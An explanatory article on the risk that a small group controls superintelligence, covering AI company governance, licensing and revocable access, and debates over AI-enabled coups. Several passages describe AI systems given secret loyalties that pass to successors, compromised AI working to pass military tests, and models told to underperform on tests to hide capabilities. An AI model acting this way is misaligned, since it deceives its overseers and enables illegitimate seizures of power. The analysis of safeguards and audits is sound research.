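# Control of superintelligence by a small group, and licensing and revocable access as remedies

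## What is meant by control of superintelligence, licensing and revocable access

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work, including strategy, science and persuasion. No company or government had announced such a system by early December 2026, though several companies are trying to build one. One danger is that the system does what its operators want, but the operators are few and everyone else has to live with the result. Much of the writing on superintelligence's dangers concerns a different one, that the system escapes everyone's control. People who worry about control by a few have proposed licences, which a public authority could grant to the builders and later revoke, and access that somebody else can cut off.

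*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes leading AI projects running millions of superintelligent systems at once, each thinking many times faster than a person. Controlling them would be more like commanding a workforce or an army than owning a single machine. The controllers are the people whose instructions the systems follow in practice, regardless of who has authority under the law or a company's charter.

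### Why alignment does not settle who gives the orders

An AI is intent-aligned if it reliably does what its operator wants, whether or not that is good. Such a system would design a vaccine on request, and it would also supply the names and addresses of everybody likely to join a strike. Achieving intent alignment would make orders effective without settling who gives them. It would probably make that question more important, since an AI that follows instructions unreliably is a poor tool for a would-be dictator.

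Developers may well be wise to align an AI to something better than an operator, such as the law or the interests of everyone, but somebody has to choose that target and train the system on it, and could have chosen differently. 80,000 Hours give the example of military AI that its makers train to be loyal to a head of state instead of to the rule of law. They also describe secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions that someone puts into an AI during its development so that it serves one person or group while appearing to work normally. Even the official operator would then be wrong about who controls the AI.

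### Ownership, authority and practical control

"Control" can mean at least three things. Legal ownership means owning shares in a company and, through the company, having a claim on the model and its earnings. Formal authority is the right, under a charter or constitution, to make decisions and to appoint or dismiss the people who make them. Practical control is the ability to give the system instructions it will follow, which requires either a working login or a copy of the model and machines to run it on.

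In a small family firm the same people have all three, but at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, they are divided among different people to an unusual degree. The company filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced the closing of the sale on 20 November. It now has five classes of stock. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) sets them out, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains them for lay readers.

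| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | One share, in a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
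| T | One share, in the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The general vote decides shareholder resolutions and elects three of the seven directors, so the founders' single share decides both. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has five seats for trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote. Anthropic intends them to have no financial interest in the company. The trust's role has grown by design. It began by electing one of five directors and was to move up to three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

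The founders' 50.1% does not let them fill a majority of the board, and the trust has no vote on ordinary shareholder resolutions. Both powers depend little on how much equity the holder owns. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity and can do so without losing a say over the controlling share. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company by Zinner's figures, but have no general vote.

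The founders' controlling share lapses once the number of founders in the company that holds it has stayed below three for 90 days. If enough founders remain but no majority of them agrees on how to vote, the 50.1% is cast in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The trust's share has no expiry date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that after the founders' share lapses, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up in any year. The lapse depends on founders leaving, not on how capable the company's AI has become or how they have used it.

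Who is really in charge under this arrangement is debatable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and expects the founders largely to run the company for as long as their share exists. Citing the filing, Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, despite the trust's four seats. The trustees choose directors, the directors supervise executives, and the executives and their staff decide how to build and train Claude, so a trustee's wishes could be lost at any step. Two of those executives, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are also founders and directors.

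Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has held about 26% of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Microsoft about 27%. Only the Foundation appoints the board, which gives it formal authority over the company (Pritchard, 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*). Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Foundation also has a large financial stake in the company it oversees. Its equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*). Two chief executives from banking joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026, which Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connects with a possible stock market listing in 2027.

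OpenAI is also the best-known case of formal authority failing in practice. On 17 November 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it had the authority to do. Investors applied pressure and employees revolted. The employees had no votes on the board, but the company could not function without them. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted for it were on their way out (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

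Staff can use that kind of leverage to defend a leader or abandon one, but only while they are hard to replace. A controller whose AI systems did the staff's work would have much less to fear from a walkout. Practical control can also grow inside an institution without any change to the formal arrangements. In a fictional scenario used by 80,000 Hours, an AI company holds three of nine seats on a government council and never wins a contested vote, but it gets its way because its systems draft most of the council's proposals and filter the information that reaches the other members.

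### Licences, and the four places where access can end

In this debate, a licence is legal permission to build, hold or run an AI system, granted on conditions by an authority that can suspend or withdraw it. Revocable access is any use of an AI system that someone else can end, whether by contract, by order or by technical means. The two overlap, but withdrawing a licence only makes further use illegal, and the system keeps running until someone complies or enforces the withdrawal. A technical cut-off stops the system without the user's cooperation, though it may have no legal authority behind it. To enforce a withdrawal against an unwilling developer, a licensing body would need some physical or technical control over the system.

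Control can be applied at four points. The closest to the public is the user's account. A developer that sells access over the internet keeps the model on machines it controls and lets customers send requests to it, so the developer can close an account almost immediately without affecting the model.

The weights, the numbers that training produces, define the model behind the account. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model without its maker's permission. To end that access, the holder has to delete every copy, or a third party has to keep the only usable one, perhaps by holding the decryption key. Neither is possible with an open-weight model, whose maker has published the weights for download. Anthropic's own rules provide for monitoring the movement of weights. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the company must notify its trust before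 certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

Developers need data centres to run their models' weights, and they often rent them. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. This gives practical leverage to firms with little or no voting power. Google, for example, has no general vote at Anthropic but supplies it with computing. If a supplier stopped providing computing, it would interrupt everyone's use of Claude, including the founders'. Zinner cautions that although the suppliers' contracts give them rights if, for instance, rent goes unpaid, this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to put pressure on the company.

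Finally, engineers could design AI chips to stop or slow down unless they have a signed permission that expires and needs renewing. The restriction would apply wherever the owner installed the chip.

### Whose access ends

Access can be cut off at any of these four points. Who loses access is a separate question, and the two possibilities are easily confused in discussions of "revocable AI".

In revocation against users, the controllers or a government cut off people and firms that use a model. A developer might close the account of a suspected criminal, or a government might order the developer to stop serving a foreign country. There can be excellent reasons to do this, but it does not reduce the controllers' power, because they still have the model and can still instruct it. If a developer serves a hundred companies and cuts off ninety-nine, it loses revenue but can otherwise do everything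 it could before, while ninety-nine potential rivals can do less. Even the threat of revocation gives leverage to whoever can cut off access, because a hospital system or an army that depends on the model has a strong reason to stay on good terms with them.

Revocation against controllers means that an outside body ends the controllers' own use of the system. This reduces their power because they can no longer give orders that the AI carries out, but it is much harder to arrange. Closing customer accounts or banning sales would not work, because a developer can use a model privately. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already deploy some models that they have not released to the public. The outside body would have to reach enough of the weights, data centres or chips to leave the controllers without a working copy.

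Changing the people who control a system is different from stopping it. If Anthropic's trust replaced its directors, and the new directors replaced the executives, the system would keep running under new controllers. Likewise, if a government seized a model instead of stopping it, the old controllers would lose their power and the government would gain it.

### When concentration counts as extreme

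*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, starts from the sociologist Max Weber's account of power as the ability to carry out one's will despite resistance. Its definition has three conditions, all of which must be met: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. These conditions separate extreme concentration from ordinary market dominance, since most companies that dominate a market don't threaten anyone's political freedom.

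Stead and Hobbs report that NVIDIA accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A competition lawyer would call these markets highly concentrated, but they do not meet the definition of extreme power concentration. NVIDIA's customers may pay more than they would like, but they can still vote, earn wages and go to court, and a rival or a regulator could erode the company's position. Stead and Hobbs see this market concentration as a possible route to the first part of the definition, because whoever controls scarce hardware can decide who can run advanced AI.

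80,000 Hours' threshold is a small number of people making all of the important decisions about the future. Even a successful coup in a powerful country would not meet it, although it could be a major step towards it. Power today is far less concentrated than in either case. By 80,000 Hours' figures, no company earns as much as 1% of world output and no country earns more than a quarter of it.

Entrenchment is the hardest part to judge. The mechanisms that Stead and Hobbs list mostly remove the ordinary ways rulers fall. A leader with loyal AI systems no longer needs generals or senior executives who might turn against them. Workers and soldiers lose the leverage they had from being needed, rivals cannot close a self-reinforcing lead, and values built into the AI can outlast the leader's death. Observers could see a group gain power and other people lose it, but they would learn whether the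 result was irreversible only when somebody tried to reverse it. Under the definition, even a very large concentration of power would not count as extreme as long as a dependable means of revocation against the controllers still worked.

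## The case that control by a few people is a catastrophic risk

Much of the worry about entrenched power of this kind begins with the possibility of a coup. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, and that this could happen in an established democracy. They think leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try. They find it more plausible that someone would first seek a moderate amount of extra power, perhaps to stop a rival from misusing AI, and then keep going, than that they would plan to rule from the start.

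The argument concerns future AI systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattack, and that run in very large numbers. The authors use an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have computers that perform about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies at once. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800, so the copies could do the work of roughly 5 million to 50 billion people. The world's research and development workforce today is about 20 million, counted as full-time posts, so the company would have the equivalent of between a quarter and 2,500 times that number. The authors lean towards the top of the range because they expect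 AI to become more efficient than the brain.

### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but few were in mature democracies. Soldiers there tend to stay loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Anyone planning a coup has to win over officials and soldiers, who often refuse. Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could remove that obstacle.

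A leader could end up with an AI workforce loyal to the leader alone, even if nobody asked for machines that would carry out a coup. In one scenario, a military buys AI-controlled robots during a crisis and has them trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots carry out an illegal order. The military AI in use when this scenario was written followed instructions and left it to human operators to stay within the law, so a system that judged orders for itself would be a departure. It would also be hard to build well. In a constitutional crisis, the courts and the president may disagree about what the law is, and an AI that refuses too readily is less useful for legitimate work. A leader with better AI advisers than anyone else could also search for a legal argument that the military's systems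 would accept but a human officer would dismiss as absurd.

Secret loyalties would work even where the official chain of command was sound. A secretly loyal system would pursue its real master's interests flexibly, in situations nobody had planned for, whereas a backdoor might only make a model misbehave when it receives a particular phrase. Secret loyalties of this kind were not yet feasible as of April 2025. Researchers had trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and inserting it into a prominent model would have taken too much technical work to hide.

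The authors expect this to change when AI does the work of AI research. An executive could then order the insertion of a hidden loyalty without involving any human colleague, and the resulting systems could make their successors loyal as well. Detection would also improve, because auditors could use AI to test a model on enormous numbers of inputs, study its internal activity and search its training data. The authors worry that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to its models and data, though they don't claim that hiding a loyalty will be easier than finding one.

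Exclusive access is dangerous even if no government or army has deployed AI widely. Employees of AI companies already use versions of models with few of the safety restrictions found in the public versions. As the models become more dangerous, companies will have good reasons to let fewer employees use them, but a chief executive could claim an exemption, and a head of state could demand access on grounds of national security. Automation would shrink the group further, since researchers replaced by AI would no longer need access. The remaining people could conceal how capable their systems were by instructing them to do badly on tests. When the report appeared, companies did not have to tell the public what their internal models could do.

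### One route from start to finish

These risk factors can reinforce each other. In the paper's hypothetical example, one director runs a government project that develops all of a country's most advanced AI. The director gradually replaces the project's researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. This looks like ordinary automation, and it probably speeds up the work. He then orders the systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes that loyalty on to the next.

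The project is so far ahead that no outside body has the expertise to audit it properly. Defence contractors use its AI to design drones and communication networks because they would otherwise fall behind, and the AI's hidden loyalty spreads into what they build. The armed forces test this equipment and find nothing wrong. So far the director has kept all his legal authority and has shown nobody a reason to remove him. When he quarrels with the president, he orders the machines to act.

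The director wouldn't need the whole military. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such plots succeed when the other forces stay out, and AI could help keep them out by disabling equipment or by telling every officer that the coup has already succeeded. Afterwards the director could replace even the people who had helped him.

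The plot is most exposed when someone first inserts the loyalty, because human researchers may still be present and AI systems that are not yet disloyal might detect the attempt and oppose it. Each later step has fewer potential witnesses. The plot also depends on the armed forces having handed much of their fighting to autonomous machines. If they had not, the director would have to build weapons in secret, which might be possible once AI can both design and manufacture them.

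A coup of this kind would capture one country. But according to the post that introduced the report *AI-enabled coups*, someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or in whichever country led in superhuman AI.

### An estimate of 23%

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, a LessWrong pseudonym, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, if superintelligence arrives this century and its developers achieve intent alignment. The estimate appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026. If there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold, the overall risk is a little under 12%, excluding any risk in worlds where they don't.

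More than half of the 23% involves a head of government. One of the two largest routes is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. A small group already runs an autocracy, so it would need only the lead in AI. The other route is the head of a democratic government allying with a leading AI company, where the politician would supply the police and the army and the company would supply the models.

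Routes that involve only company leaders come to about 8%. The main reason nonplus gives is that a company's own government can notice its growing power and block it. A partnership with the head of government removes that obstacle. The 8% depends heavily on governments being able to see what companies are doing, which secret loyalties and hidden capabilities would prevent. Davidson and colleagues think leaders within AI projects are the people most likely to insert secret loyalties. If companies are likely to be good at concealment, the figure for company leaders should be higher.

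All of these numbers rest on judgement. nonplus describes the ranges as wide and says that they combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can make someone's opinions consistent, but it adds no observations, and there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Comparing the figure with, say, 18% would be a poor use of it. The ranking of the routes is probably more reliable, because a head of government already has coercive power, while a chief executive would have to acquire it.

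### Concentration without a plot

Power could also become concentrated without anyone trying to seize it. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar drew attention to gradual changes that get less notice than military coups. She co-wrote the coup report and also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, so the two are not independent assessments.

Governments have selfish reasons to look after their citizens, according to 80,000 Hours. Healthy, contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies provided most of a government's revenue, those reasons would weaken, and ministers would have more reason to please the companies. Elections might continue, but with very fast technological change, much could be decided between them. Davidson and colleagues compare this reliance on AI companies for revenue to the "resource curse", in which governments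 funded by natural resources tend to become less accountable to the people they would otherwise have to tax.

A company or country could also outgrow everyone else. A company that starts with 1% of world output and doubles in size every year relative to the rest of the world would have 99% after a little over thirteen years. 80,000 Hours thinks something like this is possible for a developer with a monopoly on the best AI, but notes many complications that make it less likely. The company would have to keep both its monopoly and its faster growth the whole time, during which a government could tax it or break it up, or a competitor could catch up.

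One company could become very wealthy without a handful of people ruling, because a company with a hundred thousand employees has many people who can object or leave. For the profile's argument to hold, the company must also replace most of its staff with AI, or a few people inside it must seize control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why people who are losing influence might fail to stop this, even if they organise. Voters could try to use the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits on influencing policy and public opinion, and the policies they win make them richer still. The paper is about people losing influence to AI systems, so it supports the claim that ordinary people could gradually lose their leverage, but it doesn't show that a small group would gain it.

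### Why such rule could last

Human supporters get tired and grow old, and they change sides when they think a ruler is about to lose. Obedient AI systems would do none of these things, and they could train their replacements to have the same aims. According to the coup report, leaders could use such systems to stay in power indefinitely. 80,000 Hours adds that a regime that ruled the whole world would also have no foreign enemies.

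This reasoning assumes that the loyalty will survive many generations of AI and circumstances that nobody foresaw, which would be hard to engineer. Loyal AIs also can't stop two dozen rulers from falling out with each other. If the group controls only one country, other countries could intervene, although Davidson and colleagues point out that governments might permanently bind themselves not to intervene against one another.

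The length of the rule matters because unchecked rulers have done great harm in much shorter periods. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. 80,000 Hours expects people willing to seize power to have other bad traits too, and thinks even well-meaning rulers would be tempted to disregard other people's interests once nobody could punish them. A kind ruler could still do lasting damage by making the moral blind spots of one era permanent, as the Romans or Victorians might have done with such power. 80,000 Hours calls these specific arguments more brittle than the intuition that a handful of people shouldn't decide everyone's future. It also grants that completely secure rulers would have less reason to repress anyone. Some writers defend concentrated control as the safer course.

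### Rules, audits and shared access

The coup report recommends that developers and governments agree on rules for the legitimate use of AI and publish them in government contracts and in the documents that describe how a model should behave. AI systems should follow the law. Systems that do AI research should refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. Governments should not use AI for partisan purposes, militaries should buy it from several suppliers, and no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

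Such rules are aimed mainly at workforces loyal to one leader. They would settle in advance whose order prevails, so that a president could not decide this during an emergency. Written rules alone won't do much, so under the proposal developers would also build the limits into the systems and have several independent groups try to break them.

Audits would look for secret loyalties in the models, training data and code. They would have to start early, because by the time a military tests a system before buying it, AI that was already compromised inside the company may have worked hard to make sure the system passes. The proposal therefore calls for security inside the companies that holds even against senior executives, who have the most to gain from tampering and the authority to waive ordinary controls.

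Sharing frontier AI among several institutions would prevent exclusive access. 80,000 Hours suggests releasing the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise giving them to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. A legislature with AI advisers as good as the president's would be more likely to spot a legal manoeuvre before it succeeded. Auditors with AI as good as the developer's would be better at finding hidden loyalties, so the audits depend partly on sharing.

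80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. If nonplus is right that most of the risk involves a head of government, this is a serious problem for any plan that gives the executive more control over AI companies. Davidson and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and advise against merging AI development into a single national project unless other dangers make it necessary.

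### Whether existing institutions would step in

Most people in power would lose if somebody else took over, and they already have courts, newspapers, regulators and armies to help them resist. 80,000 Hours accepts that these defences might be enough. It also accepts that AI may never become as capable as the argument requires, or that would-be rulers may not trust AI enough to attempt a takeover.

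The armed forces are a particular obstacle to a takeover. Steckler (2026), a former company commander, was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He writes in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with full control of the internet and the power grid. The US military has over 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, and it changes slowly. Some of its cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and its nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

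Steckler argues against the idea that rogue AI will overthrow governments. Human plotters would have an advantage over rogue AI, because a head of state can lawfully order the military to automate and can spend years doing it, but slow procurement would still delay them. Davidson and colleagues reply that a coup needs only part of the armed forces, and that rapid advances in weapons would put every military under pressure to automate before its rivals did. Steckler's examples are a good reason to doubt that automation would happen quickly. They matter much less for a head of government who takes over from within, using AI for surveillance, propaganda and selective prosecution of opponents, because that kind of coup doesn't require robots.

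Institutions also have to notice a power grab in time to stop it. The coup report points out that competition cases often take years, that American law allows a monopoly if the company has not behaved anti-competitively, and that delaying political action is usually easier than starting it. By then, people may rely on AI advisers to understand events, and 80,000 Hours worries that these advisers could subtly favour the companies that built them. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, the Council on Foreign Relations (2026) reports that almost all the foreign policy experts it asked thought governments were failing to keep pace with AI and that AI companies were already gaining power relative to the public sector. That is evidence that governments are slow, though falling behind on regulation is a much smaller failure than missing a coup.

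Davidson and colleagues concede a real risk that a leader on the way to seizing power would remove the new safeguards. They argue that no one person could remove some of them, such as contract terms that the technology itself enforces, and that others would be harder to abolish if they worked efficiently and people understood the reasons for them. Safeguards might also prevent a tempting opportunity to seize power from arising. Davidson and colleagues hope that powerful people will support these protections because any of them could end up on the losing side. That motive is strongest while nobody knows who will win, and they want the protections in place before AI can give meaningful help with a coup.

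## The case that a few controllers are safer than many

Sharing frontier AI among more institutions would make a coup harder, but it would also give more people access to a dangerous technology. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Herd (2026) argues that the danger outweighs the benefit once AI could take over the world, design superweapons or quickly build more capable AI. He argues that the fewer people control the first such systems, the better, but he thinks wide access to today's models, including downloadable ones, probably makes the world safer.

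Herd's essay grew out of a written debate with cousin_it, a pseudonymous poster on the forum LessWrong. The two privately exchanged about ten rounds of drafts over a month and published while still disagreeing. Neither wants the outcome they defend, and both would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, or that its builders made it act on human values instead of obeying its owner. Herd expects that, on the present course, either a few people or many will control obedient AI, so he wants to know which is worse.

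### Why wide access might not last

Herd set out the strategic half of his argument in a 2024 post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* If many people owned AI that follows orders and can improve itself, any of them could tell it to hide, build automated factories in secret, make itself smarter and attack once it had found a weapon that worked. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, although all do better if everyone cooperates. Cooperation often survives when the game is repeated, because players can punish a traitor in the next round, but here the first attacker might win for good. Decent owners would hesitate to risk mass destruction, which would give the most ruthless the advantage.

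A commenter pointed out that if a first attack would be decisive, the first group to build such an AI could use that advantage to stop anyone else from building one, and access would never become wide. Herd replied that responsible people might find such an act so bloody that they would put it off until somebody worse did it. After more discussion, he came to expect that the first group would try it anyway. That would leave a small group in control whether or not that was safer.

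His argument doesn't require most weapons to favour attackers. If there were ten kinds of catastrophic weapon, and defenders had an independent 90% chance of being able to stop each, they would have only a 35% chance of being able to stop all ten. Felix Choussat, who works on AI proliferation, makes a similar case in *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* An attacker can concentrate on whatever the defenders have neglected, or release two pandemics at once, while the defenders have to pay for protection against every possibility. For example, spending hundreds of billions of dollars on missile interceptor research wouldn't help them stop a bomb in a shipping container.

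The number of possible attackers would grow too. Choussat explains in *How powerful AIs get cheap* that training an AI of any fixed ability costs less as algorithms and chips improve, even while the best models become more expensive. He compares this with cryptography, where high costs helped the US government keep a near-monopoly until the 1970s. In 1943, the Navy paid $50,000 for each of its code-breaking machines, about $1 million today. Then academics published strong encryption methods, personal computers became fast enough to run them, and the government's controls had collapsed by 2000. This did little harm because encryption mainly protects people, but the same loss of control over a technology that mainly helped attackers would have been a disaster.

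### Whether policing would concentrate power anyway

Governments could allow wide access and police it. But Herd expects dangerous work to fit in ever smaller sites, perhaps underground or in orbit, so inspectors would have to watch more of what people do with computers and factories. Whoever ran that surveillance would have the concentrated power that wide access was supposed to prevent. The owners of the strongest AI could instead use it to protect everyone from weaker systems, but they could also use it to attack.

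Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, shares much of the fear. He argues that the power superintelligence will confer, including easier access to dangerous technology, is a more fundamental danger than an AI that goes rogue. But he doesn't conclude that a few people should be in charge. In the talk *Which Future?* (2026), he notes that surveillance has been essential to fire, nuclear and aviation safety, and that it gives the watchers power over everyone else. He wants technical limits on what the watchers can learn. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, could let a screening service check a DNA order for dangerous sequences without reading the order. Nuclear inspectors could use a physical zero-knowledge proof to confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design.

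Nielsen says nobody yet knows how to build a whole surveillance system this way, and Herd accepts that one might be possible. Herd's argument that surveillance leads to concentrated power therefore depends on an unsolved engineering problem that nobody has shown to be insoluble.

### Whether defences would keep up

cousin_it replies that a world with better weapons would also have better defences. If someone's AI designed a virus in a basement, someone else's AI could design the cure, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. Nielsen is less hopeful, because societies often defend themselves through institutions, which change more slowly than technology does. Fire is an old and familiar danger, and the United States was still spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety in 2014.

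Attackers and defenders already use AI in cybersecurity, and the evidence on which side benefits more is mixed. The think tank CNAS (2025) judged that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, but warned that this might not last. A systematic review, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), concludes that attackers will probably gain more in the short term and that defenders might gain later if they coordinate. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the possible changes as significant and difficult to measure.

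One of CNAS's worries is that the best AI will become expensive to run, which would help well-funded attackers. That is a reason to fear powerful organisations more than wide access. But a good record in cybersecurity wouldn't answer Herd's argument, because defenders have to succeed in every field. Software companies can also send out a fix within days, which nobody can do for eight billion immune systems.

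One reply to Choussat argues that some weapons that favour attackers are desirable. It claims that ordinary people gained political influence because a peasant with a gun could kill a knight, and that they will keep that influence only if they can still hurt the powerful. This is more convincing for guns than for engineered viruses, because a peasant could aim a gun at a knight, while a pandemic would kill other peasants too.

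### What secure power might do to a ruler

The other half of Herd's argument is psychological. He thinks most people wish others more good than ill, and that rulers have been cruel mainly because they were frightened, greedy, badly informed or competing with rivals. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would not need anyone's labour or land and would not have to fear rebellion. Making every subject rich would cost the ruler almost nothing, and the ruler could learn the truth by asking the AI. Herd concludes that although the struggle for insecure power has made people worse, secure power would tend to make its holder a better person over decades or centuries.

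Herd's main historical example is Russian serfdom. Freeing the serfs would have impoverished the nobles, and some of the worst abuse seems to have come from nobles facing financial ruin. Herd says everything he knows about the period came from asking two AI models. He also blames bad information for many deaths under dictatorships. A Soviet regional party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production in later years.

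Both sides of the debate cite King Leopold II of Belgium. Herd says he brutalised the Congo for rubber, a motive that a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't have. cousin_it points out that Leopold treated Belgians well, and concludes that abuse depends mostly on how much power a ruler has over the victims. We can't separate these explanations using his case, because he had both more to gain and less to fear in the Congo than in Belgium. A ruler with superintelligence would have no economic motive and complete impunity, a combination no historical ruler has had.

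A critic commenting on Herd's essay summed it up as "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The critic argued that rulers who hurt people whenever they stood to gain a little were evil in the ordinary sense. Herd answered that profit would no longer matter, but rulers want other things too. The reply to Choussat says that many people have an urge to dominate that is much stronger than their altruism. Superintelligence would make domination as easy as generosity. A ruler could also harm people for their supposed good, as in cousin_it's example of a ruler who imposes conversion therapy on gay people.

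Choussat argues for some optimism on the grounds that Google's staff could ruin most of their users' lives by revealing private data, yet very rarely do such things. But those staff also have employers and courts to worry about, so their restraint is weak evidence of how someone without those worries would act.

Herd's ruler would have a very long time to correct early mistakes. One participant in the discussion doubted that this would be enough, because people often improve only when something in their lives is wrong. The ruler might also make some strange change to their own mind before starting moral reflection. Suppose that each day the ruler has a chance *a* of beginning serious reflection and a chance *b* of doing something that permanently prevents it. Even with unlimited time, the chance that reflection ever happens is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so it is certain if *b* is zero but only one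 half if *a* and *b* are equal.

The AI would influence the ruler as well. Herd expects most people who reflect for long enough to arrive at something like libertarian utilitarianism, which values other people's welfare and freedom. The same participant replied that an adviser could just as well tell the ruler, correctly, that Confucianism or Christianity would make them happier. Whoever trained the adviser might then decide what sort of person the ruler became. cousin_it doubts that a ruler would accept an AI that argued back at all. Herd answers that a superintelligence would be honest by default, so a ruler who wanted flattery would have to ask for it and would remember asking. But he concedes in a footnote that leaders will ask because they like flatterers, which weakens one of the main differences he sees between his ruler and historical ones.

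The ruler would not be an average person, and Herd accepts that contests for power favour bad people and make them worse. But he thinks most people now in powerful positions would still produce good results in the long run. If one person gained control of a superintelligence and could keep it as long as they liked, he puts the chance of a good to very good outcome at 90–99% and the chance of a very bad one at 1–10%. He calls an outcome good if the people living in it, and many thoughtful people alive today, would on the whole approve of it.

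He also says that his guesses are as unreliable as the intuitions he criticises, and that all of this is far too uncertain to bet the future on. A range as narrow as 90–99% is hard to reconcile with those statements. Even 99% leaves a one in a hundred chance of something like rule by a sadist whom nobody can remove.

Herd also prefers a few controllers because the more people have advanced AI, the more chances there are for somebody to build one that escapes control. Without that risk, he says, he would be undecided between a few controllers and many. His case is therefore weaker if we assume that AI will reliably obey its owners.

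### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of the dispute is over questions of fact, even where nobody can test them yet. These include whether some catastrophic weapon has no defence against it, and whether inspectors can detect dangerous work without learning everything else.

How long rivalry would last is also disputed. cousin_it expects several overlords to compete, and those who spend least on ordinary people to win. Herd thinks the period of intense competition would be brief, and that even 1% of a vastly larger economy would give people more than they have ever had. Choussat suggests that generous rulers could protect their share by threatening catastrophic retaliation, as North Korea deters the United States with nuclear weapons.

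Better forecasts wouldn't settle the whole disagreement, because it is partly about values. Choussat doesn't think inequality is bad in itself if the people at the bottom live well, while his critic thinks the distribution of power matters most. They also disagree about facts, since the critic expects comfort without power to be short-lived. But someone could believe that a kind ruler would keep everyone comfortable for ever and still object to being a subject. Herd gives this objection little weight because he thinks voters in democracies don't have much say either. People who agreed on every probability could also disagree about whether to accept a higher risk of extinction for a lower risk of permanent tyranny.

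### A single project under several governments

Herd thinks control by a small cooperative group would probably be safer than control by an individual, and that it would be much better if the public directed the group through a democratic process.

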